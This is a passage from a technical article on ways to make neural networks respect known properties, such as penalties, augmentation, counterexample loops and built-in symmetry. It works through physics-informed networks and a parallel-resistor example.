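where ε is the size of the residual and the user chooses k and c. With k = 1 and c = 1, a place with no residual still gets half the average density of points, and a place with nine times the average residual gets five times the average density. Redrawing discards old points, which can make a counterexample loop cycle, but the constant c keeps some points everywhere. In more than 6,000 training runs on six problems, this method and a hybrid that keeps the old points were significantly more accurate than earlier ones and needed fewer points.

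Other versions keep the number of points fixed. One described in *Efficient Global-Local Fusion Sampling for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) keeps points whose residual exceeds a threshold and replaces the others. *Finite basis physics-informed neural networks with hard constraints for viscous fluid flow* (2026) studies fluid flowing around many obstacles. In that study, the points added early on were in areas where points were sparse or where the method of enforcing the boundary conditions created steep gradients. We would expect additions in sparse areas if the network overfits between collocation points.

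### Comparison with standard solvers

For u″ = −u, a PINN is a poor choice. A classical Runge–Kutta method solves the equation from 0 to 2π in about 630 steps of 0.01, with an error below one part in a billion. This takes a few thousand arithmetic operations and no training.

The same holds for many larger problems. According to the review *Beyond Data-Driven* (2026), standard solvers reach machine precision with much less computation than PINNs use on forward problems with simple shapes and linear equations. Their convergence theory is also well developed, while PINN training isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.

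PINNs can save time when a user needs many related solutions. *Optimizing Parameterized Physics-Informed Neural Networks to Solve Multilayered Static Linear Elastic PDEs* (2026) describes a network that predicts how a solid deforms in many configurations. After 6.2 minutes of training on the equations alone, the network for a single layer took 0.0025 seconds per configuration, compared with 0.47 seconds for a finite element solver, which divides the solid into small pieces. A million configurations would take 0.8 hours instead of 132. With training time included, the network is faster than the solver only for more than about 800 configurations.

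Even this comparison favors the network, because it omits the option of running the solver a few hundred times and fitting an ordinary fast model to the results. *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) cites a 2024 article by McGreivy and Hakim that attributes overoptimism about machine learning in fluid mechanics to weak baselines and reporting biases.

The most impressive PINN results come from problems that standard solvers fail on. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) looked for solutions of fluid equations in which some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. In the unstable cases, even a tiny disturbance pushes the fluid away from the singularity, so a simulation that advances in time steps tends to miss it. A PINN avoids this problem by searching for the whole solution at once. The team found several new families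 of unstable singularities for simplified fluid equations and for a flow with a boundary.

The largest residuals in the work of Wang, Bennani and colleagues were mostly between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, and for two solutions they were about 10⁻¹³, close to the precision limit of 64-bit numbers. Earlier work on one of the equations had reached only about 10⁻³. This precision matters because, given a sufficiently accurate approximate solution, mathematicians can use interval arithmetic to prove that a true solution exists near it. The researchers stress that they do not use PINNs as general-purpose solvers, and they claim no advantage in speed.

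*NewPINNs* (Chandran, Makki, Raissi and colleagues, 2026) combines the network with a conventional solver. The network outputs a state of the system, the solver advances it, and the loss is the difference between the network's prediction and the solver's result. The solver handles the equation and the boundary conditions, so their weights in the loss don't need to be balanced.

### Adding symmetries

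We can deduce that sin x is odd from its differential equation, u″ = −u, and its starting conditions, u(0) = 0 and u′(0) = 1. If u(x) satisfies these, so does −u(−x), and the solution is unique, so the two are equal. In a forward problem, the equation and its conditions therefore already imply any symmetry of the solution. Enforcing the symmetry can still help training, because training enforces the equation only approximately and only at some points.

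*Enforcing continuous symmetries in physics-informed neural network* (2022) turns a symmetry into a second differential equation. Suppose the edge of a round plate is equally hot all the way around, so that rotating the plate does not change its temperature u. A rotation by a small angle θ moves the point (x, y) to about (x − θy, y + θx). The temperature must be the same at both points, which requires

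x ∂u/∂y − y ∂u/∂x = 0

The loss then includes the square of the left-hand side. This works for continuous symmetries such as rotations and shifts, but not for a swap, which can't be made arbitrarily small. These conditions add terms to the loss, but the original problem already implies them, although the paper describes them as new constraints on the solution. In the convection problem, for example, the solution stays the same if we move forward in time by s and along the loop by βs. The condition for that symmetry is the convection equation itself, so adding it would only change that equation's weight in the loss.

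Symmetries can also connect different solutions. If u solves u″ = −u, then so do 2u and u(x + 1), with different starting conditions. In *Lie Point Symmetry and Physics Informed Networks*, Akhound-Sadegh, Perreault-Levasseur and colleagues (2023) add a loss based on such relations, so that a network that learns one solution also learns the related ones. They report that the network needs far fewer samples. This is closer to the use of symmetry in ordinary data fitting, where one known output determines another.

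*Enhancing PINN Performance Through Lie Symmetry Group* (2025) applies a symmetry to the collocation points and adds the equation's residual at the new points to the loss. The equation has to hold at those points anyway, so a fair test would compare the method with a PINN that has the same number of extra ordinary collocation points.

*Lie Symmetry-Guided Adaptive Sampling for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) comes closest to LGGA, because it uses symmetries for both labels and penalties. The method derives points with exact solution values from the symmetries. After each stage of training, it adds points where the error or the violation of the symmetry condition is large, and it penalizes both. The tests covered shifts, rotations and changes of scale, on equations including two standard wave models. But the method depends on deriving exact values first, and if a user can derive them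 for the whole domain, the network has little left to learn.

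## When should the property be built into the model instead?

Penalties, added data and counterexamples all start with a model that can break a known property, then train it not to. A hard constraint instead makes the property hold for every setting of the model's parameters. In the 1992 paper that introduced penalties for many kinds of hint (a known property), Abu-Mostafa conceded that a learner gets the full benefit of a hint whenever it is feasible to implement the hint directly, and offered penalties for the other cases. Direct implementation can mean converting every input to a standard form or designing the model's structure around the property.

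### A resistor model that cannot break the rules

Let h be an ordinary network that takes two resistances and returns any number, positive or negative. We can turn it into a model of R, the combined resistance of two parallel resistors, in three steps:

1. Average h(r1, r2) and h(r2, r1). The average, s(r1, r2), is the same in either order.
2. Take the exponential of s, which is always positive.
3. Multiply by r1 r2, which is zero whenever either resistance is zero.

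The model is

g(r1, r2) = r1 r2 e^(s(r1, r2))

Suppose h(2, 3) = −1 and h(3, 2) = −2. Then s is −1.5 and g is 6 × 0.223 = 1.34 ohms at both inputs. Training can change this value, but it cannot make g asymmetric, negative, or nonzero on the edges.

Dividing out the zeros of R gave the network a harder function to learn. For g to match R, e^s must equal 1/(r1 + r2), which is 0.05 at (10, 10) and 500 at (0.001, 0.001), and grows without limit near the origin. R itself has no such spike. If s never exceeds 5, the factor e^s never exceeds 148, so the prediction at (0.001, 0.001) is at least 70% too low. The error is at most 0.0004 ohms if s is right wherever it can be, so this matters only to someone who needs small resistances to be accurate in percentage terms.

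The model can also still break the other rules. For example, if s is 0 at (2, 3), g is 6 ohms, but R is never larger than either input, so it can be at most 2 ohms here. We can enforce that bound too by multiplying the smaller resistance by a factor between 0 and 1. The correct factor is the larger resistance divided by r1 + r2, which always lies between 1/2 and 1, so it has no spike.

### Averaging and standard forms

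Step 1 is an example of group averaging, which evaluates a model on every transformed version of the input and averages the outputs. Two resistors need two evaluations, but n interchangeable inputs need n!, which is 3.6 million for ten resistors. Simple models can need far fewer. For a linear formula in ten resistances, ten evaluations are enough, because shifting the list by one place each time applies every coefficient to every resistance once. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* notes that the number required for exact symmetry never falls as the class of models grows.

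Another approach, canonicalization, turns all equivalent inputs into one standard form before the model sees them. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, describe it alongside frame averaging, which averages over a small set of transformations chosen for each input. For parallel resistors, we can sort the resistances, which is fast even for ten of them. If we also use the rule that a change of units multiplies R and both inputs by the same number, only the ratio t of the smaller resistance to the larger matters:

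g = (smaller resistance) × φ(t)

The correct φ is 1/(1 + t), a smooth function of one variable. The measurement R(2, 3) = 1.2 gives φ(2/3) = 0.6, which determines the output at (3, 2), (20, 30) and every other pair with the same ratio.

Sorting usually puts a kink in g at r1 = r2, where the resistors change places in the sorted list. The function g is smooth there only if φ(1) = −2φ′(1). The true law meets this condition, since φ(1) is 1/2 and φ′(1) is −1/4, but a learned φ will usually miss it slightly.

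*Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for kernel regression that achieves exact symmetry without a computation that grows like n!. Kernel regression predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. The algorithm matches the error guarantee of ordinary kernel regression, but it needs detailed geometric information about the input space.

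### Layers that preserve a symmetry

A network can also preserve a symmetry at every layer. A layer is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way. Here is a simple one for two resistors:

(r1, r2) → (a r1 + b r2, b r1 + a r2)

Swapping the inputs swaps the outputs for any a and b. If we stack such layers, apply the same nonlinear function to both numbers after each layer, and add the two numbers at the end, the final output is symmetric. Each layer has two weights instead of the usual four. Convolutional networks share weights in a similar way, so that shifting an image shifts the features the network computes from it.

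Building in rotations in three dimensions requires more elaborate layers. In the equivariant transformer that Brehmer and colleagues tested in 2024, each basic quantity has 16 components, and the network performs about ten times as many operations per parameter as an ordinary transformer.

A built-in symmetry can also fail to hold exactly in practice. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) traced violations to individual layers and found many in networks designed to be equivariant. The main cause was aliasing, in which detail too fine for the pixel grid appears as a false, coarser pattern. This pattern changes when the image moves by a fraction of a pixel, so the network is only approximately equivariant.

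For inputs whose order does not matter, a cheaper design applies one small network to each input, adds the results, and passes the sum to a second network. This design, DeepSets, suits parallel resistors well:

R = 1/(1/r1 + 1/r2 + … + 1/rn)

The first network has to learn 1/r and the second 1/s, where s is the sum of the first network's outputs. Ten resistors need ten evaluations of the first network instead of 3.6 million, and the same model can handle any number of resistors. But 1/r is infinite at zero, so a short circuit causes the same problem as before.

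### Fixed values, monotonicity and bounds

A model can satisfy a zero condition or a starting condition exactly if we write it as a known formula plus a term that vanishes where the value is fixed. In 1998, Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis, in *Artificial Neural Networks for Solving Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations*, used such trial solutions for differential equations. For u″ = −u with u(0) = 0 and u′(0) = 1, the trial solution is

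g(x) = x + x² N(x)

where N is a network. At x = 0, g is 0 and its slope is 1, whatever N does. The loss then contains only the residual g″ + g, and the two penalty weights for the starting conditions disappear. N has to equal (sin x − x)/x², which is smooth and close to −x/6 near zero, so this construction doesn't create a spike.

Lagaris and colleagues tested the same trial solution on a damped version of this equation, using a network with ten hidden units and ten training points. They report that the solution was as accurate between the training points as at them. For a square with fixed values along all four sides, the trial solution is a formula that matches those values plus the network's term, x(1 − x)y(1 − y)N(x, y). An irregular boundary needs its own formula, and a poor choice can create steep gradients, as happened in the study of flow around many obstacles.

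The differential equation itself remains a soft constraint. Building the starting conditions into the model does not rule out the earlier curve that drops to zero between two collocation points, because that curve meets both conditions exactly.

Building in monotonicity requires restricting the network's weights. If every weight is positive and every unit's output rises with its input, the network's output rises with its inputs. We can keep a weight positive by training a number v and using e^v as the weight. But with ReLU units, such a network can only curve upward, while R curves downward. With r2 at 3 ohms, R rises by 1.5 ohms as r1 goes from 0 to 3, and by only 0.5 as r1 goes from 3 to 6. Units that level off, such as the hyperbolic tangent, allow downward curves. Such a guarantee can still reduce accuracy, since Sivaraman and colleagues got lower errors with counterexamples and their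 correction than with two monotone designs.

A final layer can enforce bounds by moving each output to the nearest allowed value. If the network predicts 5 ohms at (2, 3), the layer changes this to 2 ohms, the largest value the bound permits. When the bound is true, this never moves a prediction further from the correct value. But it can stop the network from learning, because outputs of 5 and 4 both become 2, so the loss has no slope between them. We can avoid this by adding the layer only after training, or by using a smooth function to map outputs into the allowed range.

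The same idea works for rules that connect several outputs. Suppose a network predicts that 0.7 of the current flows through one resistor and 0.5 through the other. The shares must add up to 1, so the layer replaces them with the nearest pair that does, 0.6 and 0.4. A short formula gives the nearest valid outputs for linear equations like this one, but for more complicated rules the layer has to solve an optimization problem for every prediction.

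### How many measurements a symmetry saves

In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi calculated the exact gain for linear models. They assume that the inputs are independent and follow the same bell curve. With d inputs, n measurements and noise of variance σ², averaging the fitted model over the symmetry lowers the expected squared error by

σ² a/(n − d − 1), for n > d + 1

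where a is the number of independent ways in which a linear model can break the symmetry. Take ten resistors in series, whose combined resistance is a sum, and 30 measurements. The coefficients can differ from each other in nine independent ways, so a is 9. The ordinary fit has an expected error of 10σ²/19, or 0.53σ², and averaging the coefficients leaves 0.05σ². If only two of the ten resistors were interchangeable, a would be 1 and the error would fall only to 0.47σ².

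Fitting a single shared coefficient from the start is slightly better, with an error of 0.04σ². The difference is much larger when data are scarce. With five noiseless measurements, many sets of ten coefficients fit perfectly. The formula for this case shows that averaging the coefficients in the smallest such set removes only 42% of its error. A model with one shared coefficient is exactly right after a single measurement. Building the symmetry in before training is therefore better than averaging afterwards.

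Flexible models can gain more from a built-in invariance. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) prove in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* that building in invariance to a finite set of N transformations has the same effect on the error as multiplying the number of measurements by N. For interchangeable resistors, N is the number of ways to order them, which is 2 for two resistors and about 3.6 million for ten.

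A continuous symmetry, such as rotation, also reduces the number of dimensions in which the function can vary. The error falls as n^(−s/(s + d/2)), where n is the number of measurements, s measures the smoothness of the function and d is the number of dimensions. For s = 4 and d = 6, reducing the error tenfold takes 56 times as many measurements. If the symmetry removes three of the six dimensions, it takes 24 times as many. No method can improve on this rate for all functions of that smoothness.

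These factors are upper limits, and a user with ordinary amounts of data may never get close to them. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the gain reaches the full number of transformations only as the data set grows. The factor of 3.6 million also assumes that the function could otherwise give a different output for each ordering of the inputs. The linear formula for ten resistors had just ten coefficients to learn, and its error fell only about 15-fold.

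Measurements of the effect on neural networks are inconclusive. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* used a task in which the number of rotations that leave the answer unchanged could be set from 1 to 12. In theory, doubling that number should halve the data a symmetric network needs relative to an ordinary one, which corresponds to a slope of 1. The estimated slope was 1.28, but the more cautious uncertainty range ran from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with more finely spaced data sizes gave −0.82.

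The same study found that an augmented network matched the symmetric one exactly if it averaged its outputs over all rotations at test time. The augmented network already averaged its outputs over the rotations during training, so with averaging at test time it performs the same calculation as the symmetric network. Without averaging at test time, it could not reach 80% accuracy in cases where the symmetric network did.

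### Built-in symmetry or augmentation at scale

With enough data and computation, a network might learn a symmetry well enough from augmentation to make special layers unnecessary. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) describes the debate over this as ongoing. The debate mainly concerns rotations. The ordinary transformers in the studies below are still built to be symmetric under reordering of their inputs, so they don't have to learn n! orderings from examples.

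The best-known model to drop built-in rotational symmetry is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other molecules. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, used equivariant processing. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) removed this to simplify the model and trained on randomly rotated and shifted structures. They report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that the network did not need the built-in symmetry. They also replaced much of the rest of the design, so the new model's higher accuracy does not show that removing the symmetry helped.

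AlphaFold 3 also shows the risk of relying on soft constraints. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and a prediction should have the correct one. On one benchmark, 4.4% of the predictions had the wrong handedness, even though the program penalized such errors when it ranked candidate structures.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* They trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict how solid objects move and collide. At every compute budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the equivariant transformer had about half the loss of the ordinary one. According to their fitted curve, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss.

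That advantage could be much smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant code used the processors less efficiently. When data were scarce, augmentation made the ordinary transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one, but only if training passed over the data thousands of times.

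In this comparison, both networks improved at about the same rate as computation increased. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found different rates when they trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules to predict energies and the forces on atoms. The loss fell as C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation. The last column of the table is calculated from γ.

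| Network | Geometric quantities it uses | γ | Computation needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions, with no symmetry | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

If these trends continue, the gap between the networks will widen with scale. Augmentation did not close the gap. In a test with 100 passes through 1% of the data, it kept the unconstrained network from overfitting but left γ at 0.14. Adding a symmetry term to the loss also left γ unchanged and took six times as much computation. That term compared five rotated copies of each molecule with rotated labels, so it was another form of augmentation. A penalty on differences between outputs might behave differently.

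Symmetry alone cannot explain all the differences in the table. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also found that γ rose when they let eSEN use more detailed geometric quantities, although eSEN is equivariant at every level of detail. Part of eSEN's advantage over the unconstrained network may therefore come from better geometric features. Their experiments also left out ordinary transformers, which were unstable on this task.

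Another study of molecules, *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025), suggests that a network can learn the symmetry if training encourages it in the right way. Its model, TransIP, is a transformer without equivariant layers. TransIP's predictions were more accurate when its internal representation was closer to equivariant, but both improved with more data, so one may not have caused the other. A version trained with augmentation alone became less accurate as the network grew.

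The case for augmentation is stronger for some symmetries than for others. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. It needed only a few altered copies of each shape to learn to ignore shifts, rotations or changes of size, and this learning extended to larger changes than those in training. It had more difficulty with combinations of these changes, and still more with transformations that distort angles, such as shearing, even with many copies.

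They attribute the success with rotations to the transformer's attention mechanism, which scores pairs of points using products of their coordinates. In its simplest form, the score for two points in a plane is x1x2 + y1y2, which stays the same when both points rotate together. An ordinary transformer therefore starts out well suited to this symmetry. Other networks may need more help. DeepSets, for example, did poorly on rotations in the same tests.

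Sometimes the data already contain the symmetry. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) found that convolutional networks became more equivariant when trained on more flow samples, even without augmentation. The effect was stronger in the middle of a channel than near its walls, likely because turbulence far from a wall looks similar in every direction, so the samples include many patterns that are nearly rotated copies of each other.

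Santos-Escriche and colleagues point out, however, that learned symmetry usually remains approximate because a network is trained on only a limited number of altered copies of each example. Dong and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that an infinitely large ensemble of networks trained with augmentation is exactly symmetric, though.

It isn't clear which approach is better with little data. According to the tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), recent comparisons found that augmentation can be more accurate when data are scarce, while networks that use a standard orientation improve faster as data are added. This contradicts the usual expectation that built-in symmetry matters most for small data sets. The tutorial calls for more systematic comparisons.

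Little of this dispute applies to a function like R. The symmetry is exact, and averaging over two orderings only doubles a small amount of computation, so building the symmetry in is the better choice unless the user's software does not allow it. The choice is harder when building a property in slows training severalfold, or when no one knows how to build it in.

### The four methods compared

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Properties it handles | If the property is false |
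|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | None | Extra evaluations in training, and a weight to tune | Almost any property whose violation a program can measure | Biases the model by an amount that depends on the weight |
| Augmentation | None for most flexible models | More training points | Properties that supply labels, such as symmetries and zero conditions | Adds wrong labels that compete with the measurements |
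| Counterexample loop | A proof, if the checker can give one and the loop ends | Repeated training and checking, which can take hours or days | Properties that the checker can test and that supply a label or a penalty | Keeps correcting outputs that were right, and may never end |
| Construction | Holds for every parameter setting, apart from rounding and sampling errors | A separate design for each property, and sometimes much slower predictions | Mainly symmetries, fixed values, bounds and monotonicity | Causes an error that more data cannot remove |
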